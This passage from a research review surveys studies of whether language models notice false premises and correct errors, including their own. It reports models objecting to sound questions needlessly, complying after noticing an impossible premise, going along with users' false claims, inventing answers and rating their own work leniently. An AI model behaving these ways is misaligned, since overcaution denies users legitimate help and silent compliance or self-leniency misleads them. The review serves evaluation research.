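s = log P(walk) − log P(drive),

which is positive when the model favours walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close.

A model that applied the rule "the car must be there" would favour driving to the car wash at every distance. None of the seven did this in the way a rule would predict. In each model, the score fell with distance in much the same way for both trips, and the car wash lowered it by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. In six models, this reduction was too small to outweigh the effect of a short distance, and they switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

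The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving, but mainly because it had little preference for walking to begin with. For coffee 10 metres away, its score was 0.9, or about 2.5 to 1 in favour of walking. The car wash lowered its scores by 2.5 on average, which would give −1.6, or about 5 to 1 in favour of driving. So the need to bring the car affected every model's answer, but it was one influence among several. If dates in a biography work the same way, Elsa's death in 1961 would make "ambassador until 1963" less likely without ruling it out.

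Having the model write down the purpose of the trip can be enough to change its answer. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) used a template that contained no information about cars but had the model state the situation and the task before answering. With one version of the prompt, the model recommended driving in 17 of 20 trials. It had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17, and as getting the person there in the three failures.

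The effect is fragile, though. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials with the template alone. When the researchers put the template inside each of two longer prompts of the kind used in commercial products, the model answered correctly in 6 of 20 trials with one and none of 20 with the other.

### Noticing a problem and complying anyway

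A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model missed the problem or noticed it and answered anyway. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called SaliTrap to distinguish the two cases. Each of its 1,145 requests depends on something impossible. The requests contain an average of about six numbers, which could prompt the model to start calculating.

| Type of impossibility | Items | Example | Average share avoided by 12 models |
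|---|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | 195 | Carrying sand in an open funnel | 22% |
| Unsuitable environment | 164 | Navigating by compass in a strong magnetic field | 23% |
| Violation of time or physiology | 301 | Studying the day after tomorrow to raise the mark in a past exam | 31% |
| Broken rule | 485 | Paying at a supermarket with amusement-park tokens | 31% |

The traps involving violations of time and physiology most resemble the errors about Elsa's posthumous embassy and her mother's age. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided 62.5% of those traps and 54.8% of all traps.

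To avoid a trap, a model had to identify the impossible premise and decline the task. A judge model read each answer and any reasoning the tested model showed, looking for an objection in roughly the first 30% of the text. If the tested model objected early but still produced the calculation or plan, the judge recorded compliance. Objecting only later, or not at all, also counted as failure.

In this table, the third column is the sum of the first two, and the last is the second divided by the third.

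| Model | Objected and declined | Objected early but complied | Objected early, total | Share of early objections followed by compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 68.3% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 67.2% | 32% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 71.1% | 62% |
| Kimi-K2 | 23.9% | 42.4% | 66.3% | 64% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 23.8% | 32.6% | 73% |

GLM-5.1 noticed slightly more of the traps early than Claude Opus 4.7, but avoided only half as many. Its main weakness was acting on what it noticed. MiniMax-M2.7 was weak at both noticing traps and acting on them. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because some companies hide most of their models' reasoning, so the judge has less text to search for objections.

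Wu and colleagues give a much higher figure for GLM-5.1, and write that it complied 86.2% of the time even after recognising the trap. Their formula is

index = C / (C + L),

where C is the number of answers that objected early and complied, and L is the number that objected late. Both are failures, so the index leaves out every case in which the model noticed the trap and declined. The 86.2% means that when GLM-5.1 noticed a trap and still failed, it had usually noticed early. With the successes included, it complied after 62% of its early objections.

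These percentages don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers selected requests that made a model fail. They tried candidate requests on four strong models, all of which were among the 12 tested later. When one of the four noticed the trap in a request, another model rewrote the request to hide it better. A request also had to keep causing failures when the researchers repeated it five times. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the test as a way to expose weaknesses.

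The scoring is also strict. If a model warned that the supermarket wouldn't accept the tokens but then worked out the bill at length, the judge would record compliance, even though the user would have read the warning. A biography that gave the mother's age as 190 and added that this must be a mistake would be odd, but it wouldn't mislead anyone.

### Asking the same model again

Wu and colleagues then retested four of the models, in three ways, on the cases where they had objected early but still complied. They added a hint that the premise might be impossible, told the model outright that the question was a trap with one impossible premise, or dropped the task and asked only whether the impossible thing could be done. The table shows the share of these cases in which the model now identified the problem and declined.

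| Model | Asked about the fact alone | Told it was a trap | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 95.5% | 60.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.3% | 90.4% | 89.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96.5% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 90.1% | 92.8% | 92.9% |

The models clearly had the knowledge in most of these cases, which isn't very surprising because each had already objected to the premise once. The test left out answers in which a model never objected, and those are most like an unnoticed error in a biography. The models may have known the relevant fact there too, but these results don't establish it.

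The test also included no requests with sound premises, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100% in all three columns. Telling a model that a question contains an impossible premise prompts it to look for one, and the correct answer to the question about the fact alone was always that the thing couldn't be done.

### False claims inside ordinary tasks

People often include an ordinary mistake in a request for something else. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 300 false premises, such as the one in a request to summarise Einstein's Nobel Prize speech about relativity. (He won for the photoelectric effect.) The models received each premise both alone and inside a longer task that described the user's purpose and desired output and discouraged unrequested comments.

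| Model | Corrected the premise alone | Corrected it inside a task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% |

GPT-5.1 failed to correct 89.6% of the premises it had corrected when they were presented alone, compared with 19.3% for Qwen3.5-Plus. All four models corrected at least 80% of the premises when they were presented alone, so lack of knowledge explains little of the difference.

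In some cases, the models may have stayed silent because the task told them to avoid extra comments. The researchers also wrote up to ten versions of the task for each premise and report how many trials it took to trigger a failure, so one failure among several attempts may have been enough to count. If so, the right-hand column is closer to a worst case than an average.

Chen and colleagues examined whether Qwen3.5-9B still recognised the errors it didn't mention. Its internal activations at the words of the false claim, and the probability it assigned to those words, were almost identical with and without the task. They conclude that the model recognises the error either way. But the words were the same in both settings, and the model would probably also have assigned similar probabilities to a true sentence in both. The comparison shows that the task didn't change how the model processed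 the claim, and gives little evidence about whether it had recognised the claim as false.

Their next experiment is more convincing. They computed the average difference between the model's internal numbers when it corrected a premise and when it went along with one, then added that difference while the model wrote. Qwen3.5-9B now corrected 58.2% of the 134 premises it had previously let through. In a related test, the model made corrections 50% of the time with the real difference added, but only 10% of the time with random numbers of the same kind. The added numbers were the same for every premise and contained no facts about Einstein, so the facts must have come from the model. Adding the difference also lowered the model's accuracy on a separate reasoning test from 77.6% to 61.0%.

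### Nonsense in professional language

Some models are far better than others at challenging a user, and the differences are largest on BullshitBench. Peter Gostev wrote its 100 questions, which use real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics but make no sense. One asks about the "fiduciary intensity" of a board resolution, though no such legal measure exists. Three judge models grade each answer as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance.

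Arena, a company that ranks AI models, reports results from early 2026 for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The rate of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%. Some of these scores are shown below alongside SaliTrap scores for the same or related models.

| Company | BullshitBench, clear pushback | SaliTrap, trap avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 91% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 44.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
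| OpenAI | 48% (GPT-5.4) | 41.2% (GPT-5.4) |
| Google | 20% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 27.7% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| DeepSeek | 13% (V3.2) | 14.4% (V4-Pro) |

The two tests' results differ mainly for Claude. One likely reason is that Claude Opus 4.7 was among the models whose failures determined which requests SaliTrap kept. Such selection can lower a model's score most when it would otherwise have done very well. The tasks also differ. In BullshitBench, once a model recognizes that "fiduciary intensity" is meaningless, it has nothing left to work out, whereas SaliTrap's requests include prices and distances that it can still use in a calculation. SaliTrap also records a failure if the model objects but then does the calculation, while BullshitBench can give partial credit.

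Arena suggests that a model's ability to detect nonsense depends more on particular training choices than on its size or longer reasoning. Larger models tend to score better, but Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion parameters, scored 78%, while DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion, scored 13%. Scores can also change quickly within one company. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 43%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 79% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 91%, while Google's score fell from 48% with Gemini 3 Pro to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

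Small models provide similar evidence. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on the user's own device, using 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist. The model made up answers to 69.1% of them, while comparable Gemma and Llama models did so about 26% and 13% of the time. Training is the most plausible explanation for gaps like these, but it was reached by elimination, and none of these comparisons identifies which part of the training made the difference.

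The evidence about longer reasoning is weaker. Ashita Orbis' blog post *BullshitBench v2* compared 25 pairs of results, each from one model at two reasoning levels, and found that more reasoning helped in 8 pairs, hurt in 11 and made no clear difference in 6. More reasoning tended to make Claude's answers shorter and other models' answers longer. Long answers are at a disadvantage because the judges weigh the answer against the pushback, so a model can notice the nonsense and still score zero.

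In answer to the "fiduciary intensity" question, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that the phrase was not a standard legal term, then defined it and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave the answer zero. Ashita Orbis searched for phrases such as "not a real concept" and found them in 6% of the 3,242 answers graded as acceptance. The true share of these answers that flagged a problem could well be higher, because the search found only about a third of the answers that clearly pushed back.

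The zero is still reasonable if the aim is to protect the user, who could end up with a scoring system for something that doesn't exist. But it means BullshitBench tests whether models challenge nonsense, which is a stricter requirement than noticing it.

### Objecting to sound questions

BullshitBench, like SaliTrap, contains no sound questions, so neither test has a false-alarm rate. The car wash study by Li and colleagues included a second experiment that shows why this matters. They wrote 100 pairs of everyday choices in which a small edit reverses the sensible answer. In one pair, the edit changes a couch, which is too heavy to carry, to a lamp. They measured

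selectivity = P(cautious choice when it is needed) − P(cautious choice when it isn't).

A model that always made the cautious choice would get every couch question right and have a selectivity of 0.

| Model | Cautious when needed | Cautious when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
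| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first of ten models on the questions that needed caution, but fourth on selectivity. All ten models were needlessly cautious more often than they missed a real obstacle. They were generally good at spotting obstacles, except in problems of the car wash type. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

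A model that is too cautious in this way would be bad at checking biographies. It would catch the mother who died at 190, but it might also reject the true claim that Karl Witte earned a doctorate at 13.

### Real questions with false premises

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested both false and sound premises using real questions. They come from CREPE, a collection drawn from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions presuppose something false, such as asking why people use only a tenth of their brains. These false premises are usually plausible, so they are harder to spot than most of the impossibilities in SaliTrap.

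Wagner took 500 questions of each kind and tried several ways of telling them apart in five models. The scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | Lowest and highest of five models |
|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.49–0.58 |
| The model's judgement of whether its answer was true | 0.54–0.58 |
| The model's judgement of whether it could answer correctly | 0.54–0.66 |
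| The model's judgement of whether the premise was false | 0.43–0.67 |
| A program that used only the words in the question | 0.59 |
| A probe trained on the model's internal numbers | 0.69–0.73 |
| The average internal difference between the two kinds of question | 0.74–0.78 |

In every model, both internal measures outperformed all of the model's own answers about the question. The models therefore had some information about the premises that they didn't use even when asked directly. The comparison somewhat favours the internal measures, because Wagner built them from labelled examples and the models had none. But training a similar program on the models' confidence hardly helped, with scores of 0.50 to 0.58.

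The internal signal is also far from perfect. The probes had scored 0.97 to 0.99 on a different set of questions, but a program that used only the words in those questions scored 0.87, so differences in wording accounted for much of the probes' success. CREPE's sound and unsound questions are much more alike.

Wagner then told Llama 3.1 8B to point out any false assumption instead of answering. The model had explicitly challenged none of 120 false premises without this instruction, but challenged 74% of them with it. It also challenged 57% of 120 sound questions, in one case wrongly denying that Neosporin is an antibiotic. Qwen2.5 7B challenged 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound ones, so its objections did not help identify which premises were false.

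Applying the instruction only to the 35% of questions that the probe rated most suspicious worked better. Llama then challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones. CREPE's usual mix is 25 false premises and 75 sound ones per hundred questions. On that mix, Llama would make about 10 correct challenges and raise 10 false alarms with the selective version, compared with about 18 correct challenges and 43 false alarms with the instruction alone.

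A model can challenge a false premise without correctly explaining what is wrong with it. When Llama and Qwen were told to look for false assumptions, an automatic check matched Llama's challenges to the known corrections for only 47% of the false premises, and Qwen's for 61%. The check can miss correct explanations that are worded differently, so the real figures may be higher. All five models are small, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and Wagner notes that larger ones may judge premises better when asked.

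## Whether models judge their own text more leniently than other text

In the tests on absurd premises, the user supplied the premise, so a model that went along with it may only have been complying. But no user asks for a biography in which Elsa Marlow's mother dies at 190. If a model would reject that age in a user's message but doesn't correct it in its own reply, the difference must come from where the claim appears or who wrote it, not from ignorance of human lifespans.

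For errors that researchers plant, it matters a great deal. For errors that models make themselves, the evidence is thinner and more mixed.

### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025, since revised) places identical errors in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In Tsui's example, the question is what 1 + 1 is, and the wrong answer is "The answer is 3." When both are in the user's message, the model corrects the user at some length. When the user's message contains only the question, and the wrong answer is inserted in the model's turn as if the model had just written it, the model continues from there by ending the reply without adding anything.

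Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's message).

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. On the easiest questions, Claude Sonnet 4 had an accuracy of 99.7% when the error was in the user's turn and 42.7% when it was in the model's own turn, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.427/0.997 = 57.2%. A model that corrected both equally often would have a blind spot of 0.

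Tsui used three sets of errors. The first has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, each with a plainly wrong answer. The second has 1,313 school mathematics problems, each with a mistake that GPT-4.1 inserted into the worked solution. The third has 448 harder mathematics problems, with mistakes that a language model actually made when solving them. The table gives the average accuracy of 14 open models that do not reason before replying. The last column shows their accuracy when Tsui added "Wait" after the error.

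| Set | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's turn | Model's turn, plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5% over the 14 models. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, two of the few commercial models for which an experimenter can write the start of a reply. A smaller test with logic puzzles and shuffled objects gave a similar average, 62.8%.

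Models differ widely on the trivial questions, although Tsui describes the effect as consistent across models. When the error was in its own turn, Llama 4 Scout reached the right answer 97.6% of the time, while two Qwen3 models did so 0.4% of the time.

The two versions also differ in whether the model is asked to respond to the text containing the error. A user's message calls for a reply, but nobody asks the model to check an answer it has finished. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate this difference from the difference in who wrote the text, and therefore claims an effect of conversational role, not of authorship. So the experiment measures whether models correct themselves unprompted, as a model writing a biography would have to, rather than how they judge their own text when asked.

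### Why the correction doesn't come

Tsui's explanation is that models have seen very few examples of self-correction. People who write example answers for training produce polished text without false starts. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on", in several collections of training examples. In five ordinary collections, the median example contained none. In two large collections of text by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

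Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. The natural continuation after "Wait" is to recheck the answer rather than stop. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Every item contained an error, so the test can't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

Tsui then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and its blind spot fell by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, so the training probably taught a habit of correcting errors rather than mathematical facts. The percentage slightly overstates the improvement, because the blind spot also shrinks when the model gets worse at correcting errors in the user's message. On the trivial questions, accuracy rose from 13.6% to 61.9% with the error in the model's turn, but fell from 79.7% to 67.8% with the error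 in the user's message. Measured against the original 79.7%, the remaining blind spot would be 22%, not the reported 9%.

Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, also showed the difference internally. Tsui used the method Lepori and colleagues had applied to possible and impossible events. He took a model's internal numbers at the last word of an error in the model's turn, subtracted those for an error in the user's message, and averaged the differences. The resulting direction encodes whose turn it is. Subtracting it while Llama processed an error in its own turn raised accuracy on the school problems from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, while subtracting a random direction of the same size raised it only to 2.8%. At the highest strength, Llama occasionally wrote the marker that opens a new reply before correcting the error, as if its own sentence were a message from the user.

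This direction can't be the full explanation, since accuracy was 65.2%, about twice as high, when the error was in the user's message. Adding "Wait" also barely moved the models along this direction, so the word must work in some other way.

Models that reason before they reply generally have little or no blind spot. With the error in its own turn, Qwen3 14B averaged 11.7% correct answers across the three sets with reasoning off, 86.8% with reasoning off and "Wait" added, and 84.3% with reasoning on. Many current models reason by default, so the 64.5% average blind spot probably overstates the problem for them. However, a Llama 8B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a blind spot of 13% on the school problems and 49% on the trivial questions, perhaps because the trivial questions don't seem to need checking.

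In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) offer a mathematical theory of the effect. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal numbers, and this disturbance grows or shrinks with each further word. The spectral radius, ρ, describes whether the disturbance grows in the long run, and the theory predicts a blind spot whenever ρ is at least 1. Researchers could measure ρ in a model before testing it.

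The theory has weak support, though. It assumes that a user's error arrives as fixed text and a model's own error does not, but in Tsui's experiment both were fixed text. Its formula for how strong a push "Wait" must give, (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), is zero or negative once ρ reaches 1, so it sets no requirement in exactly the models that are supposed to have a blind spot. Petrova and Vejsiu concede this. They also report a starting blind spot of 64.5% across four models, although their measurements for the four average 35.7% (64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%).

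### Errors the models really made

A planted error can be something the model would never have written. All these models can presumably add 1 and 1, so when one fails to correct an answer of "3", it probably isn't for lack of knowledge. A model's own mistakes, however, tend to occur where its knowledge or reasoning is poor.

Tsui also tested some of these, using errors from existing collections in which three small models had made a mistake and left it uncorrected. When the same mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. For factual errors, the kind closest to a faulty biography, Llama 3.1 8B corrected about 14 of 130 (10.8%) and Qwen2.5 7B corrected about 4 of 76 (5.3%).

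Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the share of mistakes that the models had the knowledge to catch. Even that bound may be too high, since a second attempt at a question is sometimes right by luck. But the models may also have detected more errors than they corrected, because only a right final answer counted. A model that doubted Elsa's birth in Leeds but didn't know about York would have scored nothing.

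A model can certainly leave an error in its own text that it has the knowledge to correct, but this claim holds more narrowly than the 64.5% suggests. For roughly nine in ten of the errors these three models actually made, moving the error into the user's message didn't produce the right answer. Either the models lacked the knowledge, or they failed to use it there too.

Larger models won't necessarily do better. Li has proposed that stronger models have already stopped making shallow errors, so the errors they still make are "deeper" and harder for the models to correct themselves.

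An impossible age in a biography falls between Tsui's two cases. The model made the error itself, but the knowledge needed to reject it is very common, as with 1 + 1 = 3. Moving such an error out of the model's turn could well help far more than 10% of the time. This is a guess, because Tsui's tests included no impossible ages or embassies by people who had already died.

### Correcting an answer without mentioning the error

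In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's written-out thoughts and told the model to audit its reasoning. In other versions, they gave the same instruction but also repeated the claim word for word in a user's message, a tool's output or a block labelled as memory.

Repeating the claim outside the model's thoughts made the model much more likely to say explicitly that the claim was wrong. This rate rose by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject. For Claude Sonnet 4, it rose from 53.3% to 93.3% on arithmetic, and for Llama 3.3 70B, from 0% to 93.3% on logic puzzles. Each combination had only 30 tasks, all chosen because the model had failed to correct the claim when nobody asked it to check.

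Repeating the claim inside the thoughts raised the rejection rate by only 6.7 points, so repetition alone doesn't explain the difference. Setting the claim apart visually had a larger effect. Qwen2.5 72B rejected 16.7% of the claims in its thoughts, 33.3% to 40.0% when the copy was in brackets or behind a neutral label, and 70.0% when it was in the memory block. A good part of the effect may therefore come from giving the model a distinct statement to respond to, regardless of who is supposed to have made it.

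General warnings did little. Given a prompt warning that its previous thoughts might contain errors, Qwen2.5 72B flagged 3.3% of the claims, fewer than with the plain instruction to audit.

The final answers hardly changed in any of these tests. The models often reached the right result without mentioning the wrong claim. This is harmless in arithmetic, where only the final answer matters, but the reader of a biography sees every sentence. If a model wrongly writes that Elsa was ambassador until 1963, the error stays in the text even if the next date is right.

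In a separate test, the claim's position did affect the answers. On problems that Qwen2.5 72B had earlier solved correctly, a wrong claim in its own reasoning appeared in its answer about 83% of the time, compared with at most 3.3% when the claim came from outside.

As in Tsui's tests, reasoning models usually had less room to improve. DeepSeek-R1 flagged every planted claim wherever it was placed. Qwen3 30B with reasoning on was an exception, rising from 53.3% to 83.3% with the memory block.

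### Preference for one's own answers

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models rated the same work more favourably in their own turn than in a user's message, whether or not they reasoned first. The difference was largest when the models had really written the work, so the leniency isn't limited to planted text. Merely telling them "you wrote this" had little effect.

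Other studies have models choose between two answers, one of which is their own. In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues linked models' preference for their own summaries to an ability to recognise them. Wataoka and colleagues traced the preference to familiarity. Models tend to rate text higher when they find it predictable, and a model's own text is predictable to it almost by definition.

A model that prefers its own answer may also just be right, if its answer is the better one. More recent studies therefore count only the cases in which the model's answer was worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even this isn't enough. A model that got a question wrong will probably also have trouble judging answers to that question, whoever wrote them. They replaced the model's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model and computed

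own-text premium = P(chooses its own wrong answer) − P(chooses another model's wrong answer).

In a reading test, Llama 4 Scout preferred its own wrong answers to better ones 35.3% of the time, only 6.5 percentage points more often than it preferred other models' wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with the same comparison. On average, uncertainty about the question accounted for 89.6% of the preference those studies had measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

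On open-ended requests, the larger Qwen2.5 models still gave their own text a premium, of 4.9 points at 7 billion parameters and 11.9 points at 32 billion. The premium was about zero or slightly negative for models with up to 3 billion. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports no detectable premium for a model's own text in another set of comparisons, only a general preference for text written by models.

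If familiarity causes the leniency, hiding the author's name won't help much. The draft would be just as predictable to a fresh copy of the model, so that copy would probably judge it just as leniently.

### Models checking their own news stories

Choosing between two answers is a different task from looking for falsehoods in one text. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had models write news stories and then judge the claims in them (1,337 claims from 92 stories). GPT-4o and GLM, a Chinese model, both gave more wrong verdicts when they had written the story themselves.

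This could be leniency, but each model's stories contained different claims, and some may have been harder to judge. GPT-4o gave no verdict on 56% of the false claims in its own stories, which is a sensible response to a false report about a small town if it can't look the report up. The falsehoods also came from the prompts, so the models were not checking their own accidental mistakes.

The models were generally better at confirming true claims than at rejecting false ones, and better with national and international news than with local news. But they did well on an impossible type of story about the basketball player Kobe Bryant. We would expect this if the main obstacle was missing information, because a checker has much more information for judging an impossible event involving a well-known person than for judging a plausible report from a town council.

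### Auditing a profile built from three facts

A more recent test used claims that models had invented themselves. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) introduced MirageBench, in which a model is given three facts about a user, such as an occupation, a hobby and something about a pet. It then performs six tasks for that user, including writing a dating profile, choosing a birthday present and describing the user's home. With 150 fictional users, each of the 12 models wrote 900 responses in total, and the responses from all the models contained 143,616 claims.

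A judge model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the claims into four groups. Grounded claims repeat what the user revealed, and reasonable ones go one common-sense step further. Stereotyped claims rest on what people in the same job or group are supposedly like, and fabricated claims rest on nothing. The main measure is

unsupported rate = (stereotyped + fabricated claims) / all claims.

It ranged from 35% to 49%. A human annotator agreed with the judge about whether a claim was supported for 95.0% of 400 sampled claims.

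The task explains a lot of this. The rate was 57.8% for describing a home that the model had no information about and 27.0% for choosing a present, where a known hobby is enough. A user who asks for a description of their home from three unrelated facts is more or less asking for fiction. Unsupported claims also aren't necessarily false, let alone impossible, since a software engineer, for example, may well live in a modern flat with a few plants.

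Sun and colleagues also asked the models to list what they could infer from the three facts and to give evidence for each inference. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of these inferences incorrect. So the models generally kept to what the facts supported when asked to list inferences, but not when writing a profile. This doesn't show that they would have identified the inventions afterwards, because a model making a list can leave out anything doubtful.

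For that, the audits are better evidence. After each response, the model went through its own claims and sorted them into the same four groups as the judge. These are some of the results:

| Model | Unsupported, by its own audit | Unsupported, by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 35.4% |
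| GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | 38.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

Qwen3 8B and GPT-4o mini were far too lenient towards their own claims. But seven of the 12 models, including most of the strongest, marked more of their claims as unsupported than the judge did, which shouldn't happen if models are always lenient towards their own text. Models may be less lenient when explicitly asked to sort every claim than when they give an overall rating or take an unprompted second look. The totals could also hide disagreements, since a model and the judge can both mark 41.1% of the claims without marking the same ones.

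The judge and Claude Opus 4.6 come from the same company. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured models of their own family, so the low figure for Claude in the last column may partly reflect the same bias.

The audits were moderately informative for comparing responses from the same model. Sun and colleagues tested whether responses in which a model counted many unsupported claims were also in the worse half by the judge's count. The AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.83 and was above 0.75 for nine of the 12 models. Because these scores apply to whole responses, they suggest that a model could identify which of its biographies most need checking, but not that it could find the unsupported claims within them.

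Models that reported fewer unsupported claims in their audits tended to have more of them by the judge's count, with a rank correlation of −0.60. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no real relationship. Much of the correlation comes from two weak models, Qwen3 8B and GPT-4o mini, and without them it weakens to about −0.33. Qwen3 8B reported the fewest unsupported claims but made the most, so it would still be a mistake to choose a model because it reports few.

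### Hiding the draft

If a model judges its own draft leniently, one remedy is to hide the draft during the check. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) uses this approach. The model writes questions about its draft, answers them without seeing the draft, and then revises the draft wherever the answers disagree with it.

The method comes in several versions, which differ in what the prompt contains when the model answers the questions. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft still in the prompt, so it can copy the draft's mistakes into the answers. In the two-step version, it answers in a separate prompt without the draft. In the factored version, each question gets its own prompt, so the answers can't influence one another either. This also protects against snowballing, in which a model adds false details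 to fit what it has already written.

Hiding the draft removes its bad influence but adds no knowledge. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that the method may confirm a wrong answer when the model has only its own knowledge to go on. On the planted errors in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chain-of-Verification produced less explicit flagging than repeating the claim in an outside message did, except in models that already flagged most errors.

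Song hoped that review in a fresh session would remove whatever triggers the blind spot, but didn't measure the blind spot. Tsui's results for planted errors suggest that the gain should be much larger than the slight one Song found. The results probably differ because Song's reviewers had to find errors scattered through whole documents, while Tsui's models had the error directly in front of them.

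When the draft is hidden from the model, the result depends heavily on which question it is asked. If the question is "How old was Elsa Marlow's mother when she died?", the model has no information about the woman and might make up another age, such as 87. That would replace the impossible age of 190 with a plausible but false one. The model can answer "Has anyone ever lived to 190?" without any information about her.

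## What limits self-checking

A model that rejects an age of 190 when asked about it evidently knows how long people live, so it is odd that the same model would write such an age in the first place. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, raised the general form of this puzzle: if a model can correct its answer, why doesn't it give the right answer at once? A sceptic can turn the question into an argument:

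1. A model writes what seems right to it.
2. When it checks the text, it uses the same knowledge as when it wrote the text.
3. Therefore, whatever seemed right when the model wrote it will still seem right when the model checks it.

Gemma 3 27B caught about a third of its wrong trivia answers, so this argument can't be literally true, since it implies that a model could never catch its own errors. It fails because models often write things that their training gives little support for, and because a model can use the same knowledge to judge an answer differently once it is finished. The argument is much stronger for a falsehood that the model has learned as a fact, which will seem right both when the model writes it and when it checks it.

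### Guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. If the model had strongly favored any of these dates, it would presumably have repeated it.

Kalai and colleagues blame models' guessing on the way developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost a point, the expected score would be 2p − 1, and guessing would score better only when p was above one half. Kalai and colleagues want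 the main tests to penalize wrong answers and to state how confident a model should be before it answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so training on their preferences can also reward bluffing.

The incentive to guess explains plausible falsehoods, such as Elsa Marlow's birth in Leeds, better than glaring errors, such as her mother's death at 190. No test would reward a guess of 190, which can never be right, whereas Leeds might be. A model that was only guessing the mother's age would do best with something like 80. Glaring errors therefore need another cause, such as confusing two people with the same name or subtracting correctly from a wrong birth year.

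Kalai and colleagues also proved a relation between writing and judging. They turn a model into a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They test this judge on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. Then

writing error rate ≥ 2 × judging error rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. Both corrections are small for birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If such a judge were wrong 10% of the time, the model would write errors at least about 20% of the time.

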